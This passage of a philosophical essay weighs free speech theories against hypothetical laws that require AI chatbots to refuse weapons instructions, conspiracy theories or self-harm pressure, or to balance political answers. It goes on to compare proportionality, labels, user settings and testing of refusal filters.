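Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, calls his earlier appeal to autonomy mistaken and asks, "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" He mainly objects that people use the word for too many things, including the capacity to make good decisions, freedom from interference and responsibility for one's own beliefs. He adds that his own appeal, which relied on responsibility for one's beliefs, would be mistaken even if people used the word clearly, because it was too broad. If a state may never count false beliefs as a harm, it has trouble justifying even a law against false advertising.

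Scanlon's later theory starts from three sets of interests. Speakers want ways to express themselves, audiences want information and opinions, and third parties benefit from living in a society where other people have these things. Whether the state may regulate some kind of speech depends on whether giving it that power would threaten these interests. Scanlon still thinks a government may not restrict political speech to prevent false beliefs, because that power would threaten people's important interest in making up their own minds about politics. A law against false advertising may not threaten any of these interests and could even promote them.

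This change makes the safety ban easier to defend in some cases. Suppose a chatbot tells parents that drinking bleach cures autism. Under the 1972 principle, it is hard for the state to count the parents' false belief as a reason to make the model refuse. Under the later theory, the state can count it, as long as the power to restrict false medical claims does not threaten people's interest in learning about medicine. The state would still need a much stronger reason to make a model refuse to argue against the state's vaccination policy.

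The change also makes the remaining objection less purely intrinsic, because whether a power is dangerous depends partly on how governments behave. The perfectly honest officials imagined here would be less of a threat than real ones. But even an honest official who withholds a political argument for fear that a voter will accept it damages her interest in making up her own mind. So the objection still holds, but it is weaker and depends more on the subject matter than the 1972 principle suggested.

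In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon still considers autonomy theories superior to the view that free speech serves only democracy. Other philosophers continue to use the argument he abandoned. Godfrey-Smith (2026) draws on Scanlon's 1972 paper to support broad tolerance of expression, while acknowledging that Scanlon now mostly disowns it.

### Truth

Mill defended free discussion for its benefits. He argued that officials who suppress an opinion because they think it is false assume that they cannot be mistaken. The Victorian Web explains that, for Mill, people who cannot hear objections have no rational grounds for confidence even in their true beliefs. Such beliefs become "dead dogma", which people repeat without understanding. For example, a medical student who can get a chatbot to say that vaccines are safe, but not to give the best case against them, will be less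 prepared for her first sceptical patient.

If enforcement were perfect and officials could identify falsehoods without error, Mill could no longer object that they are fallible. His point about dead dogma would remain, since the medical student needs to work through the false case precisely because it is false. Mill's argument therefore gives a partly intrinsic objection to withholding conspiracy theories, and a stronger practical one when officials make mistakes.

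Mill was writing about public debate, which he thought did more good for the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" than for the people arguing. A private conversation with a chatbot has no bystanders, so if a model agrees with a user's theory for six months, nobody else can object. But the user can ask for the other side in his next message, whereas someone reading a pamphlet has to find another one. Mill's argument therefore supports a chatbot's freedom to discuss conspiracy theories more strongly if the chatbot will argue against them when asked.

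Mill also accepted that the same words may deserve protection in one setting and punishment in another. A newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the mob has no time for discussion before somebody gets hurt. A user who tells a chatbot that he is sitting outside a clinic with a rifle is in much the same position as the mob. A carefully drafted safety ban could make the model refuse to tell him that the staff are murderers, but let it discuss the same accusation with a student at home.

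### Democracy

The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn compared democracy to a town meeting, where voters need to hear everything worth saying but not everyone needs to speak. Baker (2013) contrasts this view with that of Robert Post and James Weinstein, who hold that each person's right to take part in public discussion is itself part of self-government.

On Meiklejohn's view, a voter who asks a chatbot for the case against a new tax has a claim to hear it, whoever or whatever wrote it. On Post and Weinstein's view, a private question is at most preparation for taking part in public discussion. The objection to a refusal is stronger if she plans to use the reply in a speech. Brown discusses a related argument by Sarah Fisher, who thinks that users control too little of a model's text to count as its sole authors, but can make it their own by adopting it. A refusal comes before the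 voter has any text to adopt, so it deprives her of a possible draft rather than of her own words.

Theories that focus on voting also do not easily explain why non-political speech matters. Scanlon imagines a state that bans *Brokeback Mountain* because the film presents homosexuality favourably. He argues that the ban would be wrong not only because gay rights might come before a legislature, but also because people want to influence their society's customs and decide how to live. Similarly, a law that made chatbots refuse to discuss leaving a religion would do serious harm even in a country where religion never affected an election.

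A democratic theorist could find much to like in the bias ban. John Rawls wrote that suppressing free political speech "always implies at least a partial suspension of democracy", in a passage quoted by the encyclopedia, but a rule that adds the opposing view suppresses nothing. If a user asks whether her city should adopt rent control, an answer that gives both sides leaves her better informed than one that leaves out half the debate. If she is preparing for a debate tomorrow and asks only for the case in favour, she has a good complaint if the model adds the case against anyway. She would have little to object to under a well-drafted law, because it would let her choose.

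It is hard to assume that the bias ban could be perfectly drafted, because even honest officials have to choose whether to measure balance by equal space, expert opinion or public opinion. A voter who rejects their choice can reasonably object that the state has decided for her which views count as serious. The safety ban on weapons instructions requires no comparable choice about politics.

### Thinking with a machine

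Shiffrin bases free speech on people's needs as thinkers, whether they are speaking or listening. People often do not know what they think until they put it into words and decide whether they agree with it. They also need other people's reactions. Shiffrin points to prisoners in solitary confinement, many of whom hallucinate or become psychotic, as partial evidence that minds deteriorate without conversation.

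Of these theories, Shiffrin's best fits many ordinary uses of a chatbot. A man who is losing his faith might work out what he believes by typing his doubts into one and answering its questions. If a law made the model refuse to discuss the subject, he could still keep a diary, but he would lose something he was using to think. Shiffrin objects to laws that ban what a mind needs to develop and work freely, laws that interfere with that freedom in practice, and laws whose rationale is inconsistent with valuing a free mind. The last objection would apply to a law meant to protect the man's faith from his doubts, even if he could easily manage without the chatbot.

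Her theory gives thoughts about religion, illness, friendship and art the same basic protection as thoughts about politics. It also makes no basic exception for children, whose minds are still developing, so a fifteen-year-old with religious doubts would have much the same claim as the man. Weinstein objects that the theory would probably weaken the current protection of political speech, according to ASU News' *Free speech articles by Weinstein published*. Judges who must protect every conversation equally might, for example, protect none of them very strongly.

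Shiffrin's theory is difficult to apply to chatbots because her argument about conversation concerns other *thinkers*, who have minds of their own and can recognise someone as the person he is. If a model has no mind, talking to it may be more like writing in an unusually responsive diary. That would still merit some protection, since her theory protects diaries too, and Brown thinks it would be hasty to rule out that models help people develop as thinkers.

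The other difficulty is that Shiffrin wants people to form their beliefs free of "distortive influences". A chatbot that a company trained to keep users talking may be such an influence, especially if it praises every idea they have. If so, a rule against excessive flattery, like the one in Adam's Law, could protect users' thinking instead of restricting it. New York's proposal to shut down some companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user mentions self-harm is more troubling on this view, because it would end every conversation with the chatbot, including any that were helping.

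### A right to information

The philosopher Rubén Marciel argues that citizens have a right to information because a citizen needs to be well informed to put forward her own political views competently, and needs her fellow citizens to be well informed so that they do not support harmful or unjust policies. Brown applies the idea to chatbots.

Brown finds two readings of this right. On a laissez-faire reading, the government should leave information providers alone and let them compete. He thinks both of his imagined laws then violate the right, because they keep users from information they are looking for. On the other reading, the government has a duty to help create an informed public, which it might do by funding public media or requiring private media to present different views fairly. The two laws might then be something the government owes its citizens, so Brown concludes that the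 right people invoke against regulation could require it.

His conclusion about the laissez-faire reading is too sweeping. Marciel's reasons for the right are political, and they don't extend to everything a user may want to know. A voter deciding whether to pay for defences against pandemics needs to know whether a small group could make a dangerous virus and roughly how hard that would be, but she doesn't need the laboratory steps. So even on the laissez-faire reading, the right gives little reason to object when a law makes a model withhold those steps.

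The other reading supports adding information more clearly than it supports refusals. The man who asked for the vaccine theory would learn more from a reply that gave the theory with the evidence against it than from a polite refusal. A government that wanted informed citizens would do better to require the evidence, at least for users who can weigh it. To justify requiring refusals instead, it would have to show that people who read both the theory and the rebuttal end up worse informed than people who read neither.

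Marciel's concern for fellow citizens conflicts more deeply with Scanlon's early theory. It gives one voter a reason to want the model to refuse another voter, whose false beliefs might lead to bad laws. If the state acted on this reason, it would restrict what the second voter reads because of what he might come to believe, which the Millian Principle forbids. Someone who accepts both ideas has to decide which takes priority. It is usually better to give the second voter more information, since this serves both voters' interests and hides nothing from him.

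### How strong the objection is

The table rates how strong an objection each theory gives a user to a perfectly drafted and enforced law. Only something like a public emergency would outweigh a strong objection, while an ordinary public benefit could outweigh a weak one. The ratings for Marciel are based on the laissez-faire reading.

| What the law withholds | Scanlon in 1972 and Strauss | Mill | Meiklejohn | Shiffrin | Marciel |
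|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for making a weapon | None | Weak | None | Weak | None |
| A conspiracy theory that the user asked for | Strong | Moderate | Strong if political | Moderate | Strong if political |
| Pressure on a despairing user to hurt himself | None | None | None | None | None |
| One side of a political question, on request | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| A hidden political slant | Weak | Weak | None | Weak | Weak |

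The theories agree most about political argument on request and about pressure on a despairing user. They disagree more about conspiracy theories, partly because they value false opinions for different reasons. To avoid intrinsic objections, a legislature could keep the safety ban's provisions on weapons and pressure to self-harm, but replace its provision on conspiracy theories with a duty not to present them as fact. It could also limit the bias ban to slants that users did not ask for. The parishioners would still need an exemption for chatbots that openly argue from one point of view.

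Some philosophers would reject all the strong ratings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sceptics who deny that there is a special moral right to free speech, either because its value is no different from that of other liberties or because nothing justifies protecting harmful speech. Kendrick answers that a right can share its basis with other rights and still deserve its own name, and that it need not protect harmful speech to count as a right. Even if the sceptics are correct, the state would still need some reason to interfere with someone reading quietly at home, but an ordinary reason might be enough.

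The theories also differ on whether it matters that a user can find the same argument elsewhere. For Strauss and the early Scanlon, the wrong lies in the state's reason for withholding the argument. If officials stop a chatbot from arguing for abolishing the monarchy because a user might agree, she has a complaint even if she has three books on the subject at home. The other theories depend more on what users lose, and someone with three books loses little. Their objection grows stronger as people rely more on chatbots for arguments they once found in newspapers and libraries. It is also stronger against a law than against one company's policy, because the law leaves users no other chatbot to ask.

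## If the objection is practical, how much restriction does it rule out?

Legislators write loose definitions, and officials make mistakes and bear grudges. Many people who think a nerve agent recipe deserves no protection might still oppose a law that makes models withhold it, because they fear how the law would work in practice. How much restriction that fear rules out depends on the kind of reason for and against the law.

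An intrinsic ground for a restriction is that the output itself wrongs someone. A fake nude that a model makes from a woman's photograph wrongs her even if the man who asked for it deletes it an hour later, so her complaint does not depend on any prediction of later harm. A pragmatic ground is that the restriction lowers the risk of later harm. A nerve agent recipe wrongs nobody by itself. The state withholds it because somebody might follow it, and the case for withholding it would disappear if the recipe could never work.

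Objections to these laws can be intrinsic or pragmatic. If a law makes a chatbot refuse to give a voter the case against a tax, her objection is intrinsic, because the state controls which arguments she may consider, however fairly it enforces the rule. She would be satisfied only if the legislature took political argument out of the law, which abandons that part of the restriction instead of improving it. A locksmith has a pragmatic objection if he can't get an answer about locks because a filter wrongly flags him as a burglar. A clearer definition or a better filter would satisfy him. Critics who attack a law as vague when they really object to its aim may therefore get a clear law that they like even less.

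In *Free Speech and Hate Speech*, the political philosopher Jeffrey Howard (2019) separates three questions that people tend to conflate. He asks whether the moral right to free expression protects the speech, whether the speaker has a duty to refrain from it if it is unprotected, and whether the state should enforce that duty if it exists. Someone with a practical objection can agree with the state that the speech is unprotected and that the speaker has a duty to refrain, but still deny that the state should enforce the duty.

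A chatbot that is not a moral agent has no duties, so any duty must belong to the company or the user. Howard thinks that a person who incites a killing shares the blame for it, even though the killer made his own choice. By similar reasoning, a poisoner's free choice would not excuse a company that knowingly let its model give him a recipe for the poison.

### Distrust of officials

In 1993 the philosopher Joshua Cohen contrasted maximalist and minimalist defences of free speech. Maximalists defend it for the value of expression to speakers, listeners or citizens, while minimalists defend it mainly because governments are too malicious, corrupt or incompetent to be trusted with the power to restrict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Schauer's early work as minimalist, along with that of the legal scholar Richard Epstein. Epstein argued that Americans divided power between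 the states and the federal government, and among the branches of government, because they distrusted whoever would hold it, and he saw the protection of speech as a response to the same distrust.

Critics answer that minimalism cannot explain why a perfectly trustworthy government should respect free speech. Minimalists reply that this objection assumes speech has a special value of its own, which is what the critics need to prove.

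Minimalism applies to chatbots more easily than most maximalist theories do, because a governor who wants to hide a scandal has the same motive whether a reporter or a chatbot describes it. A theory about the value of speaking has to explain what becomes of that value when no person wrote the words. Distrust of officials also gives less protection to outputs they gain nothing by suppressing. The governor has no obvious political use for a ban on nerve agent recipes, although he might have one for a ban on "dangerous information".

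Howard gives three reasons for distrust. One is that politicians want to keep power and may use speech laws against their opponents. During the First World War, American prosecutors used a law against obstructing recruitment to imprison critics of the war, including the socialist leader Eugene Debs, who received a ten-year sentence for a speech.

Honest officials can also be wrong, and a mistaken speech law, unlike a mistaken tax, may silence the people who would have exposed the mistake. For example, if a law forbids models to question a vaccine's safety, a doctor who has noticed an unusual side effect cannot use a model to work out whether the officials were wrong.

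The remaining reason is that speech laws are hard to write narrowly, so much depends on which cases prosecutors choose. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, makes this argument about hate-speech laws. Minnesota's law on election deepfakes has a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* points out that the law depends partly on whether someone intended to "injure" a candidate or "influence" the result. Nearly every campaign message is meant to influence the result, so those words do little to narrow the law.

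These problems have different remedies. Independent courts can restrain a vindictive official, and an expiry date makes legislators look again at a mistaken rule. A company that cannot tell what the statute means needs a better definition, which neither of those remedies provides.

Howard thinks that Europe's experience with hate-speech laws shows that responsible enforcement is at least possible. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) is more critical of how Europe has applied Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which denies protection to people who use the convention's rights to destroy the rights of others. In 1988 Strasbourg upheld a German ban on neo-Nazi speech, citing democracy's right to defend itself. By 2004 the exception had widened beyond people who would abolish democracy. Strasbourg applied it to a British man whose window poster called for Islam out of Britain, citing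 "tolerance, social peace and non-discrimination". When the court applies Article 17, it skips the usual test of whether the restriction was necessary.

### When one restriction leads to another

The European example suggests a slippery slope but doesn't prove one, because a series of decisions can grow harsher without the early ones causing the later ones. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* sets out the standard reply to slippery slope arguments, that people can accept the good decision now and refuse the bad one later. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) answers in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that different people may make the later decision. A future legislature might cross even a clear line between banning weapons instructions and banning criticism of the army.

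Volokh still thinks that anyone who warns of a slippery slope should explain how the first decision would make the second more likely. His main example is the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. He lists six ways this might happen, including changes in public attitudes and political momentum, and finds only two fairly plausible. One is that a register would make confiscation easier, because the police would know which houses to search. The other is that it might give them legal grounds to search those houses.

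Falling costs are also the most plausible way for one restriction on chatbots to lead to another. Imagine that, to block weapons instructions, a law requires every model to check requests against a government office's central list of forbidden subjects. The system costs $50 million to build and $5,000 to extend to a new subject (both figures are invented). A later governor who wants every chatbot to refuse questions about his finances needs to add only one entry, because the system already exists. If each company had built its own filter instead, he would have to make all of them change their filters, and some would probably refuse or tell the press.

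Demands for equal treatment could also broaden a law. If models must refuse to insult one religion, believers in other religions can reasonably ask for the same protection, and political parties and professions can follow. Each extension might look fair by itself, but together they could make it hard to get a model to write a joke about anybody.

In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, Hugh LaFollette warns that slippery-slope arguments sway people even when the details are vague, and that a better argument can usually replace even a sound one. This applies to the central list, where the best objection is that one office should not control what every model refuses. That would be a reason to avoid the list even if nobody had yet misused it. A legislature could meet this objection by leaving the filters with the companies or by requiring a court to approve each new subject.

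Volokh does not think slippery slope arguments are always decisive, since societies have to accept some restrictions and the risks that come with them. He adds that firm constitutional limits can make modest restrictions easier to pass, because people who fear the next step can rely on the courts to prevent it. People who want safety rules for AI therefore have a reason to welcome strong protection for political outputs. If American courts made clear that no state may dictate a chatbot's politics, a civil libertarian could support a narrow weapons rule with less worry.

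Rejecting a narrow rule may also lead to a much broader one. If a chatbot then helps someone kill hundreds of people, legislators may pass the broader rule within weeks.

### Who bears the cost

Even if officials are reasonably trustworthy and one restriction is not very likely to lead to further ones, the law will still burden someone. European judges ask whether a law's benefits justify the freedom it takes away, but philosophers who write about self-defence and war divide that question according to who bears the burden. Howard brought their distinction into the debate on free speech.

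The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a restriction *narrowly* proportionate if the people it targets are liable to bear the burden, meaning that imposing it does not wrong them. Usually they are liable because they already had a duty not to do what it restricts. A thief is not wronged when a chatbot refuses to write him an exploit, because he had a duty not to steal. A company with a duty not to supply thieves can be made to pay for testing and filters. But even wrongdoers are liable only up to a point, and nobody thinks a state may execute people for hate speech. A fine that bankrupts a careful developer after one failure in a million conversations would probably exceed what the developer is liable to bear.

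A restriction is *widely* proportionate if its benefits justify the harm it does to everybody else. When a law requires a model to refuse, most of this harm comes from over-refusal, which affects people such as the network administrator, who did nothing wrong. The benefits must also justify the chilling of lawful speech and the risk that a later government will abuse the law.

Nobody knows how much a restriction aimed at a rare disaster reduces the risk. Suppose a rule on nerve agents makes AI models wrongly refuse 10,000 students and researchers a year, at a cost of $20 each, or $200,000 in all. Suppose also that an attack would kill 1,000 people and the government values each life at $10 million, so preventing one attack is worth $10 billion. The rule is then worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 50,000. That seems a small reduction, but no experiment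 could show whether the rule achieves it.

Some philosophers reject this kind of addition. On Scanlon's approach to morality, we compare the strongest reason any single person has on each side instead of adding up small losses. A student's wasted afternoon counts for very little against a stranger's death, so the rule would be easy to justify even if it inconvenienced millions of students. But each stranger faces only a tiny risk of dying, and philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to weigh the death itself or the risk of it.

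Wide proportionality explains how the law can rightly protect speech that morality forbids. A man who asks a chatbot for a leaflet calling a religious minority vermin has a duty not to spread it, and the chatbot's provider arguably has a duty not to help him. A legislature might agree and still not require the chatbot to refuse, because officials would eventually use the power to require refusals against people who criticise a religion's leaders. The man would then have a legal right to do something wrong, much as people have a legal right to break most promises to friends.

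That conclusion depends on the officials, so it may not hold in every country. A country with independent judges and a free press might reasonably require the refusal, but one whose ruling party appoints the judges should not.

### Counter-speech

A restriction can be proportionate but unnecessary. If a milder measure would prevent the same harm, the state has no good reason to use force. The best-known alternative is counter-speech, answering harmful speech instead of banning it. Howard notes that bans may also backfire by angering the people they silence. A user whose chatbot refuses to discuss a conspiracy theory may take the refusal as evidence that somebody is hiding the truth.

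Counter-speech is often a burden on the people who have to supply it. A member of a despised minority may not want to spend her evenings replying to people online who call her vermin. Chatbots ease this burden because they can describe a conspiracy theory and give the evidence against it in the same reply. The evidence then reaches the person who needs it with almost no effort, and experiments suggest that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

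Answering harmful speech with argument has limits. Nobody can refute a working recipe for nerve gas. Someone in despair may act before an argument can help, and a model that does not pressure him in the first place would serve him better.

### Labels

Daxton Stewart and Jeremy Littau, who studied American laws on political deepfakes, think mandatory labels are the most effective remedy likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, according to First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* A label leaves the message in place and lets the audience decide how to judge it.

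Whether labels work depends on what they tell people. In experiments described by MIT Sloan, Martel and Rand showed more than 14,000 Americans true and false headlines, some with warnings like those Facebook used. The warnings helped even people who distrusted fact-checkers. A label disclosing only that AI wrote a message seems to do less, judging by PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. But in a separate experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If a chatbot had to add warnings to known conspiracy theories, its users might trust a new one more because it had no warning.

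Chomanski and Lauwaert's *Automated Propaganda* (2025) opposes any legal duty to label political content made with AI. They argue that people draw poor conclusions from the fact that a bot or a language model produced a message, and that the threat from organised disinformation is overstated. According to Brown, they also think a labelling law invites abuse. If labels make people believe a message less, officials have a reason to check their opponents' messages for traces of AI more closely than their allies'. A mayor could investigate a critic's AI-made video, for example, and ignore one that praises her.

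The argument about abuse seems to conflict with the argument that labels don't improve debate, since officials would gain little from labels that everyone ignores. Chomanski and Lauwaert could answer that a label might damage a message's credibility without helping anyone judge it better. For example, viewers might distrust a true video because a label says AI made the pictures.

The worry about abuse is strongest when officials choose which messages to investigate. It is much weaker when software marks every output automatically, because a video the mayor likes gets the same mark as one made by her critic. But if every output is marked, people learn very little from the mark about any particular message, and GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* warns that labelling all AI-generated content as synthetic may not be enough. Officials could also still choose whom to punish for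 removing the marks.

Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that people's interests in judging information well and in recognising other people's self-expression together justify labelling AI-generated content. Platforms could add these labels voluntarily, which would give users much of the benefit without giving officials a new power, although platforms can also favour some speakers over others.

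### User settings and penalties for misuse

A company can let users decide what their chatbot refuses. Parents might turn off romantic role-play, and a man who knows he becomes suicidal at night might, while he is well, set his chatbot to refuse certain conversations after midnight. Gamblers already do something similar when they ask casinos to turn them away. User settings work particularly well for political slant, since one user may want a debating partner and another a neutral summary.

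Settings work when the person at risk, or that person's parent, controls them. They do nothing about weapons, because a would-be poisoner would switch the refusal off. They also do little for someone who is already in crisis when they first open the app.

The state can instead punish people who misuse a model's outputs. Chiacchiaro (2025), in *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, shows that state deepfake laws often take this approach, requiring intent and exempting people who disclose that they used AI. Such laws burden lawful users very little. They also fit narrow proportionality well, because a court can examine what a person did and meant before penalizing them.

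But punishment comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for a fraudulent letter, because the victim can recover the money, but not for a nerve agent attack, because the attacker may not expect to survive. Punishment is also useless when the user is the victim. The case for requiring refusal is therefore strongest when the harm is grave and irreversible and neither argument nor the threat of prison is likely to prevent it.

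### What models change

Legislators have to guess how an ordinary speech law will affect editors and speakers, but they can partly test a restriction on a model before it takes effect. A regulator could run a proposed filter on thousands of sample requests, publish how many lawful ones it blocked, and delay the law until that number fell below a fixed limit. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek makes a related proposal for social media. She argues that platforms make too many decisions to judge one by one, so the legal test should be whether the whole system strikes an acceptable balance of errors.

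Such a test needs a large sample. If a filter wrongly stops none of 3,000 lawful requests chosen at random, the regulator can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. On a service that receives 100 million lawful requests a day, that would still allow up to 100,000 wrongful refusals daily. The sample must also include questions a government would prefer people not to ask, and the regulator must repeat the test whenever the company changes its model.

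Testing therefore helps most with objections about error. It cannot measure how a future governor will use the power, or how many people will stop asking questions because they expect to be watched. It also does not help the voter with an intrinsic objection, who would still object to a filter that blocked every argument against the tax and nothing else, even though its error rate would be zero.

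A rule for models also reaches every user at once. Imagine that 1,000 newspaper editors read an unclear law independently, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it forbids a certain story. About ten will drop the story and the other 990 will print it. If all chatbots instead share one filter with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 1% chance that nobody can get the story from a chatbot. The average loss is the same, but if the shared filter is wrong, there is no other chatbot whose answer could reveal the mistake.

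A weapons rule works better if it covers every model, because a poisoner needs only one that will answer. For political argument, a uniform rule strengthens the argument from distrust of officials, since an official who once had to intimidate hundreds of editors would have to change only one rule. However, a company can correct a mistaken filter in an afternoon, while Debs spent more than two years in prison before the president released him.

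### Five outputs

The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of output. For some, the grounds for restriction depend on the details. An image made from a real child's photograph wrongs that child, whereas the case against an image of an invented child rests mainly on the risk that it will encourage abuse or hinder investigators. Most conspiracy theories are dangerous only because of what believers might do, but one that accuses a named shopkeeper of kidnapping children also wrongs the shopkeeper.

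| Output | Ground for restriction | Main objection | Type of objection | Could redrafting meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse imagery of children | Intrinsic if it depicts a real child, otherwise mainly pragmatic | The rule may also block medical teaching and serious art | Pragmatic | Mostly, with a narrow definition and exemptions |
| Weapons instructions | Pragmatic: someone may follow them | The rule may block researchers and make wider controls cheaper | Pragmatic | Mostly, by listing the weapons covered and keeping the filters out of officials' hands |
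| Encouragement of self-harm | Both: the pressure wrongs the user and may kill him | Models may refuse novelists, counsellors and people who need help | Pragmatic | Mostly, by covering only pressure on a particular user |
| Conspiracy theories | Mainly pragmatic, but intrinsic if they defame someone | The state decides what adults may consider, and may be wrong | Both | Not if users ask for the theory, but a duty not to present it as fact would avoid most of the objection |
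| One-sided politics | Pragmatic if it may sway elections, intrinsic if a hidden slant deceives users | The state decides which arguments people hear, and has a stake in the answer | Both | Not if users ask for one side, but a disclosure rule could deal with hidden slant |
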